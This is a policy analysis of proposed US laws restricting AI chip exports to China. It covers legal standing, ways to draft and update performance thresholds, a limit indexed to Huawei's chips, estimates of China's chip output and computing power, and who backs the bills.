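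A flat denial would give a challenger a better chance than Esquel had. "Shall deny all licenses" is about as clear a prohibition as Congress can write, and a Blackwell license would plainly violate it. The certifications for H200s are much harder to attack, because judges rarely second-guess an official's view of what harms national security. In a dispute over whether a workstation falls under the exclusion, the challenger's chances would probably be somewhere between those two.

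The challenger would also need standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the license caused and that a court could remedy. The natural defenders of a chip ban mostly lack one:

- Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue because the executive ignored a law they voted for, after *Raines v. Byrd* (1997).
- A congressional committee that never received its certifications has a stronger claim, especially if its chamber authorizes the suit, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether that is enough.
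- An American AI company could complain that the chips strengthened a Chinese rival, but it would have trouble tracing a lost sale to one license.
- An American cloud company whose own order arrived late because Nvidia served China first has perhaps the best case, if it can prove why the order was late.

Suing over a failure to enforce is even harder. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that two states had no standing to demand more arrests under immigration law. The Court generally leaves decisions about whom to prosecute to the executive.

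Exporters, by contrast, can easily show an injury. If Commerce applied the ban to a chip that Nvidia thought was exempt, Nvidia could sue, though section 1762 would limit its claims too. It could also seek compensation for canceled licenses, but it would probably lose. BIS can revoke any license without notice, and in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) a federal appeals court refused to compensate a gun importer whose permits the government had revoked. Any pressure from lawsuits would therefore come mostly from companies that want to sell more.

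Secrecy makes the imbalance worse because ECRA generally keeps license applications confidential, so a cloud company might never learn that Commerce had approved the sale that delayed its order. Under OVERWATCH, two committees would get copies, but the public would not.

Congress could fix part of this by exempting the new section from section 1762, requiring Commerce to publish the chip, quantity and buyer for each license, and giving American customers with delayed orders an express right to sue. Those customers would still have to prove a real injury, because Congress cannot waive that constitutional requirement.

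Congress could also let private citizens sue exporters on the government's behalf for a share of the fine, as whistleblowers do in fraud cases. Courts have long accepted that these plaintiffs have standing. But if Congress copied the fraud law, the Justice Department could usually get the case dismissed, so these suits would work poorly if the president had approved the sale.

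## Letting the limit change: floors, ratchets, expiry dates and indexing

The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both freeze their thresholds for a time, then let the Commerce Department change them if a committee of officials from several departments votes in favor. Congress could choose other ways to let a limit change, which differ in who can move it, in which direction and when.

### Seven drafting devices

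The sentences below are model wording, not text from either bill. They use a limit of 4,800 TPP for simplicity.

| Device | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Fixed number | "The Secretary shall deny every license to send a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to a country of concern." |
| Floor | "The Secretary may impose stricter limits than this section requires, and may withdraw them, but may not permit what this section forbids." |
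| Ratchet | "The Secretary may lower the threshold by rule but may never raise it, even to a level that applied before." |
| Sunset | "This section expires on December 31, 2031." |
| Lock, then delegated updating | "Beginning two years after enactment, the Secretary may change the threshold by notice in the Federal Register." |
| Presidential waiver | "The President may permit a sale that this section forbids after certifying to Congress that it is vital to national security." |
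| Automatic index | "Each January 1, the threshold becomes one-tenth of the TPP of the fastest data center chip on sale in the United States." |

A fixed number protects against quiet changes, since only another act of Congress can alter it, but it can become outdated, as the 1997 computer limit did. If the law doesn't mention chips below the limit, companies may also argue that Congress meant to leave those chips unrestricted.

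A floor settles that argument and lets officials respond to a chip built just under the line. But the next administration can withdraw any stricter rule and return to the floor. A ratchet prevents this by making each tightening permanent. Under the ratchet Congress wrote for home appliances, the Energy Department may not weaken an efficiency standard after issuing it. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration tried to lower it to 12, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004).

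That ratchet held because environmental groups and states could sue. ECRA makes such suits very difficult for export controls. A ratchet also gives officials a reason to hesitate before lowering a threshold. If BIS lowered it too far and accidentally restricted ordinary servers, it would have to ask Congress to undo the mistake.

Expiry dates protect against inertia, which helped keep the crude oil ban in force for almost 40 years. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that Congress should generally prefer temporary laws when it responds to a newly recognized risk, because lawmakers will know more when they vote again. But in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar argued that expiry dates let politicians collect support from the same interest groups each time a provision comes up for renewal.

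Kysar's concern applies to chips, since Nvidia would have a large stake in every renewal vote. Opponents of a ban with a sunset can end it by blocking renewal, without having to pass a repeal, as opponents of the federal assault weapons ban did in 2004. ECRA's predecessor also lapsed, in 1994, and apart from a nine-month revival it stayed lapsed until 2018. Presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers because they wanted the controls, but a president who wanted to sell chips would have no reason to do the same.

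A lock followed by delegated updating guards against both a quick reversal and a permanent mistake. But drafting errors tend to show up in the first months, when officials cannot correct them. After the lock ends, officials can change the limit as they would an ordinary rule, with some extra steps.

Presidents can routinely use waivers meant for emergencies. A 1995 law required the government to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but allowed the president, on national security grounds, to suspend the penalty for delay six months at a time. Presidents of both parties kept suspending it from 1999 until the embassy moved in 2018.

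An automatic index updates the limit without a vote or an official's decision, so the limit cannot fall behind through neglect. It goes wrong when the measure it tracks changes for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose. The model wording above would relax the limit on China whenever Nvidia released a faster chip, even if Chinese chips had not improved. Tying the limit to China's best chips would avoid that problem but would require reliable information about them. A fixed yearly percentage is simpler and harder to manipulate, but it does not adjust to events.

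### Where the bills' clauses fit

The table uses the SAFE Chips Act and S. 4456, the Senate version of OVERWATCH.

| Device | SAFE Chips Act | S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | All numerical limits, during the lock | The same |
| Floor | Probably, though no clause says so | The same, except for trusted American companies |
| Ratchet | None | None, though the first-marketed date rule has a similar effect as older chips go out of production |
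| Sunset | None | Only for the initial freeze on covered chips |
| Lock, then updating | 30 months from enactment | 24 months from the AI strategy |
| Waiver | None | None for restricted chips; the certifications for covered chips work somewhat like one |
| Automatic index | None | None |

The updating clause in OVERWATCH has become stricter since Representative Mast introduced the bill. The original text, H.R. 6875, had an 18-month lock, after which changing the limit required only a committee vote, with no national security test or advance consultation with Congress. Reporters describe an 18-month period in the defense bill that matches this original lock, which is another reason to think the period is a lock and not an expiry date.

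### Changing a threshold under the SAFE Chips Act

Once 30 months have passed, the U.S. Senate's SAFE Chips Act would let the Secretary of Commerce modify the technical parameters in three steps.

1. A majority of the End-User Review Committee approves the change.
2. At least 30 days before publication, the Secretary briefs the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee.
3. The Secretary publishes the change in the Federal Register.

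The briefing must describe the change, give its expected publication date and explain in detail why it is in the national interest. It must also assess how the resulting sales would affect China's leading AI companies and its military and cyber capabilities, and whether the United States would keep its advantage in computing. ECRA already requires the president to notify these two committees before amending the export regulations and to explain why, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. The SAFE Chips Act adds the 30-day requirement and the list of what the briefing must cover.

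The text does not prevent the vote and the briefing from taking place during the lock, so Commerce could publish a change on the first day after the 30 months end.

The End-User Review Committee's main job is deciding which foreign companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy are the other regular members. Treasury joins "where appropriate," according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. If Commerce and State wanted to raise a threshold and Defense and Energy objected, the change would fail on a two-to-two tie unless Treasury took part and sided with Commerce. The bill doesn't specify who decides whether Treasury takes part.

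The committee's rules make it harder to loosen a restriction than to impose one. It can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* also requires a unanimous vote to make a foreign company a validated end-user, which can receive certain goods without individual licenses, but only a majority vote to take that status away. The SAFE Chips Act requires a simple majority to either tighten or loosen the chip limit. Officials could therefore raise the limit for all of China with fewer votes than they need to take one Chinese company off the Entity List.

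### Changing a threshold under OVERWATCH

The U.S. Senate's S. 4456 sets out a longer procedure, and the U.S. House of Representatives' June text uses the same one. After the lock, BIS may add or modify parameters if:

- the change "poses no adverse impact" on US national security
- Commerce consults the same two congressional committees at least 30 days before the change takes effect
- Commerce also updates the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy by then, together with the other departments on the Operating Committee for Export Policy and in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence, and sends the update to Congress
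- the Operating Committee approves the change by majority vote.

The procedure applies separately to covered and restricted chips. To make Nvidia's B200 eligible for a license, officials would have to raise two of the limits for restricted chips, TPP from 21,000 to more than 36,000 and density from 21 to more than about 22.5. The B200 would then be a covered chip, and each sale would still need the certifications to Congress.

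Like the certifications for H200 sales, the national security condition is strictly worded, but no outside body checks whether it has been met, and the bill does not even require a written finding. Consultation also leaves the decision with Commerce, since the committees can object to the change but cannot block it.

Commerce, Defense, Energy and State sit on the Operating Committee. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired it from 2015 to 2021, describes its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Intelligence officials can attend meetings but do not vote. About 1 percent of license applications reach the committee, and its chair, a Commerce civil servant, decides most of them without a vote. ECRA allows majority votes only on a few subjects, such as commercial communications satellites and jet engine technology.

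OVERWATCH would therefore give the committee an unfamiliar job, because setting a national chip threshold is a policy decision. Kim explains that the committee's members apply existing policy to particular cases, and that a department unhappy with the policy was expected to get the regulations changed elsewhere. The civil servants on the committee would probably ask their political superiors how to vote on a threshold.

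If each department has one vote, a change needs three of the four, so Defense and Energy can block it together. The proposed Export Dispute Resolution Act would weaken such a veto in disputes over licenses for countries under a US arms embargo. The committee would decide these disputes by majority vote, but the chair could decide if no majority formed, according to LegiList's *Export Dispute Resolution Act*. OVERWATCH has no such rule for thresholds, and adding one would let a Commerce official break a 2–2 tie.

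### How hard a change would be

Both votes protect the limit from a Commerce Department acting alone, but they protect it much less from the president, who appoints the heads of all the voting departments and can tell them what to support. If the White House wanted to raise a threshold after the lock, the main obstacles would be a few weeks of paperwork and the embarrassment of explaining the decision to Congress. Presidents overcame a similar obstacle every time they raised the 1997 computer limit.

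The executive branch also controls who votes. BIS regulations set the membership of the End-User Review Committee, and a 1995 executive order sets the membership of the Operating Committee. A president could, for instance, amend the order to add Treasury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7151* (2024), an earlier bill on the Entity List, would have written into law that each member of the End-User Review Committee has one vote. Neither chip bill has a comparable clause. Congress could change this by naming the voting departments in the statute.

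It could also require the Secretary of Defense to agree in writing to any loosening of the limit. Kim opposed a 2021 proposal that would have let one department's view dominate license decisions, arguing that it would upset a balanced process. That objection applies less to rare changes in a national threshold than to decisions on thousands of license applications. But a president can replace a defense secretary who refuses, so this requirement too would mainly make loosening the limit harder politically.

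The word "modify" may limit how far a threshold can be changed. In *MCI Telecommunications v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an agency with power to "modify" a requirement could make only moderate changes to it. Raising a threshold from 4,800 to 6,000 would probably qualify as moderate, while raising it to 100,000 would come close to repealing the ban. ECRA's limits on court review would make this hard to test in court.

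Congress could provide that no increase in the limit takes effect until Congress approves it by joint resolution, with a guaranteed vote. Commerce would do the technical work, and the limit would stay where it was if Congress did nothing. Congress cannot simply give its own committees a veto, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it can override an executive decision only by passing a law. The European Union's AI Act does use a similar veto. It lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the most powerful AI models unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects.

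### Whether the lock also stops Commerce from tightening

Taken alone, the updating clauses would bar Commerce from raising or lowering a statutory threshold during the lock. After the lock, Commerce would need the same committee vote to do either.

The statutory limit would work as a floor on restrictions, because neither bill takes away Commerce's other powers under ECRA. During the lock, Commerce could still restrict weaker chips, by rule or by a letter to one company. It could also refuse every license for an H200 under OVERWATCH, since the bill never orders it to approve one. The bills order denials without giving anyone a right to export, so a chipmaker would have a weak argument that the new, specific section displaces these general powers.

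It is less clear whether Commerce could extend the mandatory denial itself. The SAFE Chips Act bans licenses for any chip classified under 3A090, in addition to those over its numerical limits. If Commerce added a test of memory speed to 3A090, the ban might automatically cover the newly listed chips. But under a rule the Supreme Court described in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a law that cites another by section number usually adopts the text as it stood when the citing law was passed, which would exclude later additions. However, the SAFE Chips Act gives a date for its TPP formula and none for the 3A090 list, which suggests that its sponsors wanted the list to stay current.

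Congress could remove the doubt by covering items in 3A090 "as in effect on the date of enactment or as later expanded." Additions to the list would then extend the ban, and deletions would not shrink it below its original scope.

OVERWATCH prevents Commerce from tightening controls in one area, the bill's license exemption for trusted American companies. The exemption lifts two license requirements in the current regulations, and Commerce could not restore them by rule, even if it found chips were leaking to China. Commerce would have to write stricter standards for becoming a trusted company or rely on other parts of the regulations.

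ECRA requires officials to evaluate the effect of controls on American technological leadership "on an ongoing basis." During a lock, they could tighten controls in response to these evaluations but could not loosen them.

### The 4,800 line from 2022 to 2026

Suppose Congress had written a limit of 4,800 TPP into law in October 2022, when BIS first used that number, with one of three mechanisms for letting it change. The table compares the limit with the TPP of Nvidia's leading data center chip at the end of each year. Each ratio is the chip's TPP divided by the limit.

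| Year | Leading chip | TPP | Fixed number | Limit rising 50% each October | Three-year sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.3 (limit 4,800) | 3.3 |
| 2023 | H100 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 2.2 (limit 7,200) | 3.3 |
| 2024 | B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 3.3 (limit 10,800) | 7.5 |
| 2025 | B300 | 60,000 | 12.5 | 3.7 (limit 16,200) | No limit |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 29.2 | 5.8 (limit 24,300) | No limit |

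Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Its TPP here comes from the 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Nvidia lists for training. Nvidia's inference figure of 50,000 trillion relies on a compression technique and would give a TPP of 200,000.

With the limit fixed in law, the performance of the best American chip rose from about three times the limit to 29 times. The limit's usefulness depends on what Chinese companies can make for themselves, so the higher ratio alone does not make it outdated.

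Even with a 50 percent annual increase, the ratio would have grown. The limit would have passed 15,832 in October 2025, making the H200 legal two months before Trump announced the H200 sales, with no tariff, volume cap or laboratory test. A 25 percent increase would have kept the H200 banned, with a limit of about 11,700 in 2026 and a ratio of 12. Holding the ratio at its original 3.3 would have taken an average increase of 72 percent a year. The limit would then have been about 42,000 by 2026, and China could have bought B200s.

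An index tied to Nvidia's leading chip would also have raised the limit by two-thirds in 2025 because of a single number format. The B300's TPP is two-thirds higher than the B200's because the B300 is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but the two chips are about equally fast at 8 bits. The limit would have risen whether or not 4-bit speed mattered for the uses that worry Congress. A drafter could reduce this risk by averaging several formats or capping the yearly increase.

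Under the sunset clause, the law would have expired in October 2025. The House held no votes that month because of a government shutdown, so the law could have lapsed even if renewal was popular. If Congress had renewed it in time and restored the original ratio, the new limit would have been about 18,000, high enough to allow the H200 but not AMD's MI325X. Congress could schedule reviews with less risk by guaranteeing a vote on a new limit every few years and keeping the old one in force if the vote fails.

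## Tying the limit to China's best chips

In August 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) proposed tying the limit to the performance of Chinese chips instead of American ones. Its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, described this "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Based on the published specifications of Huawei's chips, the rule would have blocked exports of the H200 to China, but whether it blocked the H20 would have depended on which Huawei chip was used to set the limit.

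### What the committee proposed

The letter asked Commerce to adopt these terms:

- American companies could sell China chips that are at most a marginal improvement on the most advanced chip China can make itself "at a commercially relevant scale."
- BIS would set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment of China's chips made with medium or high confidence.
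- China's total AI computing power, from its own chips and imported ones, could not exceed 10 percent of America's.
- Chinese customers could rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same limit, but the companies would have to screen them and keep them from training frontier models.
- American buyers would get chips before Chinese ones.

Moolenaar did not say how large a "marginal" improvement could be. In the letter, he asked for a regulation, but Congress could write the formula into law and let officials set only the yearly numbers.

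The proposal resembles an older doctrine called foreign availability. By the mid-1980s the Export Administration Act, a predecessor of ECRA, generally barred Commerce from requiring a license for goods that the target country could get from non-US sources in sufficient quantity and comparable quality. The president could keep the control if dropping it would harm national security. Goods made inside the target country counted, so Huawei's chips could have qualified. ECRA has no such bar and states only that unilateral US controls are generally less effective when the same goods are widely available from foreign sources.

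Under the older doctrine of foreign availability, a good Chinese chip would not end an export control if China could make only a few. The committee's rolling threshold would rise with the quality of any chip that China made at commercial scale, and only the 10 percent cap would limit how many American chips could then be exported to China.

Like David Sacks, Moolenaar wanted China to depend on American hardware, but he argued that selling "even moderately better chips" than China's own would hurt American AI companies. Sacks's case for competing with Huawei sets no upper limit on the performance of exported chips, since a better chip competes more effectively.

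### The rule in numbers

Huawei's best chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its speed at 0.76 times that of an Nvidia H100. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 910C's is about 12,000.

The newest model, the Ascend 950, is slower. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000 (2,000 × 4). According to Epoch AI, the research group that published Cottier and Bye's study, Huawei probably shrank the chip's two computing dies from about 665 square millimeters each to 400 because it now relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 has two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses cheaper memory that runs at 1,600 gigabytes per second. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, uses memory that runs at 4,000.

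The table assumes that "marginal" means 10 percent. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second, and the last column counts only the main link between chips, in both directions.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 9 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Limit 10% above the 910C | 13,200 | 10 | 3,520 | 880 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
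| Limit 10% above the 950DT | 8,800 | 11 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

The H200 exceeds both limits on speed, density and memory. Its memory bandwidth is 50 percent above the 910C's, and its TPP is almost twice the 950DT's, so it would be barred under any reasonable reading of "marginal."

The H20 fails the test based on the 910C because its memory is too fast and its link slightly exceeds the limit. It passes every test based on the 950DT. If the limits are based on the 950PR, the memory limit drops to 1,760 and the H20 fails again.

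This explains why officials seemed to contradict each other about the H20. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* described the H20 as far better than anything Chinese companies mass-produced, especially in memory. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Huawei already had an equivalent. Huawei's 910C was five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, but the H20 had 25 percent more memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports a newer claim that Huawei's Atlas 350 card has nearly three times the H20's performance. Officials could cite that figure to support selling the H20 or cite memory bandwidth to oppose it.

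If the rule took the highest figure for each measure from different Chinese chips, an American chip could exceed each of them by much more than 10 percent on some measure. Adding 10 percent to the 910C's speed and the 950DT's memory bandwidth would allow a chip with a TPP of 13,200 and a bandwidth of 4,400 gigabytes per second. That chip would be 65 percent faster than the 950DT and have 38 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. A drafter could avoid this by requiring each American chip to stay within 10 percent of a single Chinese chip on all four measures.

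Performance density could soon matter most, because Huawei plans to double performance with its next chip, the Ascend 960. That would bring its TPP to about 16,000, slightly above the H200's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, says that Huawei has brought one version forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. SMIC will use the same manufacturing process as for the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from more silicon, and density should stay near 10. A rule without a density test could therefore allow H200 exports once Huawei made enough 960s.

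### Systems, volume and software

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips, for a combined TPP of about 4.6 million. An Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell B200 chips reaches 2.6 million. A limit based on whole systems would therefore allow the Nvidia rack, even though its chips are far above any limit based on single chips. A Chinese buyer could then link several racks together.

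The total also exaggerates what a large system can do. Every chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. The same is true of CloudMatrix, though at a lower speed per chip. In Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips, data traveling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the system. A system limit would have to be based on test results, which are harder to get than a chip's specifications.

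China looks much weaker when measured by volume. Tiahrt wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, a figure that comes from the market research firm IDC. Baptista and Pan described the IDC report for Reuters in October in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

The 572,000 chips would match the speed of about 289,000 H200s if all were 950s, or about 435,000 if all were 910Cs. Both totals are below the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources counted in Hong Kong in November. By the quantity test of foreign availability, China did not have a substitute for the H200 in 2026, even if two slower chips can do the arithmetic of one H200.

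Software widens the gap further, because Chinese developers find Huawei's programming tools harder to use than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. A limit based on specifications would therefore overstate the performance Chinese developers can get from their chips. But better software can raise real performance on the same chip, so a limit based on tested performance would need frequent revision. Epoch AI cites a test in which one software package got nearly five times as much output as another from the same Nvidia hardware.

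### How many chips China makes

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, and Epoch AI put it at 800,000. IDC estimated that about 812,000 were shipped in China, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. These are the same kind of count and may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

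For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips. It worked this out from memory, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor:

| Chip | Memory source | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
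| 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the volume from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. Doubling IDC's half-year count gives 1.14 million for the full year, so Epoch AI's figure holds only if the second half is much stronger than the first. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei.

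Analysts compare chips using H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's speed by the H100's. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, the share reaches 6 percent. The Institute for Progress estimate that David Feith gave the Senate is far lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents at Cottier and Bye's rate of 2.5 H100s per B300. Some of the difference may come from how each group treats foreign memory and slower chips, but anyone making a yearly assessment would have to choose between estimates that differ by at least a factor of two.

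### How much computing power China has

Estimates of the country's total are further apart, partly because they cover different things and dates.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops at 16 bits for June 2025 (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second). Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached about 2.7 million by counting chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress put the 2026 total at 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

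ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates the number of chips from demand. It estimates the computing that chatbots, video generators, surveillance and model training require, then assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are running at any moment. This gives 2.8 million chips, close to the paper's direct count. The match may be luck, because the estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent, and the author considers that whole range plausible.

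Satellite images offer a more independent check on individual sites. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapor showed which ones were running.

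Images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that Horinger's three working buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these chips provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

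The study is good evidence that China's biggest sites are much smaller than America's. It is weaker evidence about the national total, because 81,000 is only 3 percent of ChinaTalk's 2.7 million and the rest is spread over many other sites.

### What the 10 percent cap would do

Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent. By those estimates, China already had about 21 percent as much computing power as the United States, more than twice the proposed cap, so BIS would have had to refuse every license, even for chips worse than Huawei's.

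That reading counts all the chips each country has. But the letter defines the Chinese side as domestic production plus chips sold into China, which could also mean the chips added each year. If American customers bought 70 percent of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, they would get about 16 million H100-equivalents, and China's allowance would be a tenth of that, or 1.6 million. Subtracting Huawei's 880,000 would leave about 700,000, before counting other Chinese chipmakers. An H20 is 0.15 of an H100 by speed, so China could buy nearly 5 million H20s, each with more memory bandwidth than an H100.

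Any statute using the cap would therefore have to choose whether to count existing stock or yearly additions, and it should count memory bandwidth as well as speed. It should also decide how to treat rented computing power, which the letter's calculation omits. The January 2026 rule has a simpler cap based only on American companies' shipments, so it requires no estimate of what China has.

### Certifying China's best chip

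Moolenaar's letter leaves the assessment to the intelligence agencies and the limit to BIS. An administration could accept Huawei's own performance figures if it wanted to sell chips, or insist on proof if it didn't. The letter also gives no instruction for years when analysts have only low confidence in their assessment. A law could keep the old limit in force until the Director of National Intelligence certified a new one.

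Officials would also have to decide what makes a chip Chinese. In December 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that Huawei's flagship chip was apparently made "in Taiwan and South Korea" (*Moolenaar*, 2025). Epoch AI likewise cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The definition also affects how many chips count as Chinese. The Commerce Department had projected that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, a quarter of what analysts think it produced with foreign parts.

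If foreign parts disqualify a chip, the 910C should never have been used to set the limit. The 950DT would qualify only if officials considered the 240,000 units with Chinese memory to be commercial scale. A stricter standard would also exclude chips made on foreign equipment, which SMIC still uses. The U.S. Senate's S. 4456 calls for an analysis of what China could do with only its own chips, made on its own equipment, but does not use the result to set a threshold.

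Beijing would have reasons to exaggerate its best chip, which would make better American chips legal to export, and to understate its total computing power, which would leave more room under the cap. If it preferred to protect Huawei from Nvidia, it could understate its best chip and exaggerate its total computing power.

A chip's performance is hard to hide once thousands of customers use it, and anyone who gets one can take it apart. It is easier to hide how many chips are made. China has largely stopped entering its machines in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports an official total for China's computing power that is more than 6,000 times what the list shows, though the two measure different things. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, in the state newspaper Global Times,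 argues that public tenders make the industry "far from opaque" and points to one by China Telecom for about 5,248 servers. Tenders show what buyers want, but not where the winning supplier got its dies and memory.

The phrase "commercially relevant scale" is meant to keep a single prototype from changing the limit, but it needs a number. A statute could, for example, count a chip only if Chinese companies had delivered 200,000 units of it in the past year and its specifications were confirmed. Under that test, the 950DT would not have counted when Huawei announced it, but it might count from early 2027 if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

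The statute should also specify whether the limit can fall. Huawei's move from the 910C to the 950 would lower the limit on chip speed by a third once the 910C went out of production, which could make an American product illegal to export after customers had ordered it.

### Whether American sales slow Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang argues that export controls gave Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. IDC's figures seem at first to support this. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44 percent, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose about 90 percent.

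But Nvidia lost about 530,000 units and Huawei gained about 270,000, so Huawei replaced only around half of Nvidia's lost sales. The H200 was also legal for most of that period, and Beijing was holding back purchases. Huawei had also grown earlier, when American chips were plentiful. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, yet Huawei's output that year grew by nearly 60 percent from the 507,000 chips that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024.

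American sales would reduce Huawei's output only if Huawei had trouble finding customers, and in 2026 it had more demand than it could meet. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that a planned 750,000 950PR chips would fall short of demand and that prices had risen about 20 percent. As long as memory and factory capacity limit production, an extra H200 mostly adds to China's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

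Sales could still slow Huawei in two ways. Competition from Nvidia would lower Huawei's prices and leave it less money for research, although Beijing could replace some of that money with subsidies. The effect on software is probably larger. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make their programs run on Ascend, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its tools. Epoch AI thinks this process is in its early stages. DeepSeek, which had failed to train on Ascend, later gave Huawei early access to V4 so that Huawei could tune its chips for the model.

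The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Sacks's. American chip sales probably slow Huawei's software development somewhat, but while memory is scarce they have little effect on how many chips Huawei can make. That could change around 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to have shrunk from 73-fold to 11-fold. If Huawei then had chips it could not sell, losing customers to Nvidia would reduce its production as well as its profit.

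## Who supports the bills, who opposes them and why

Supporters of the chip bills include Republicans who describe the limits as President Trump's own policy and Democrats who doubt he will keep them. Nvidia led the opposition until late November 2026, when it began saying that Congress and the administration should decide which chips China can buy. As of December 4, neither Trump nor Nvidia had publicly endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

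### Why the sponsors want a limit

Republican sponsors most often cite military risk. Representative Mast compares AI chips to weapons, whose sale abroad Congress has reviewed since 1976. Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford set a broader goal in the press release for Mast's bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025): "We must starve China of the compute they need to compete."

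Those goals can call for different laws. To prevent military use, officials could refuse chips to some Chinese buyers and approve the rest, but to deny China computing power they would have to refuse everyone. The military argument supports a full ban only if officials cannot reliably tell which buyers would put the chips to military use, and the record from 2026 suggests they have trouble doing so. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. A Chinese university with close army ties also bought H200s in October, despite being on a US blacklist.

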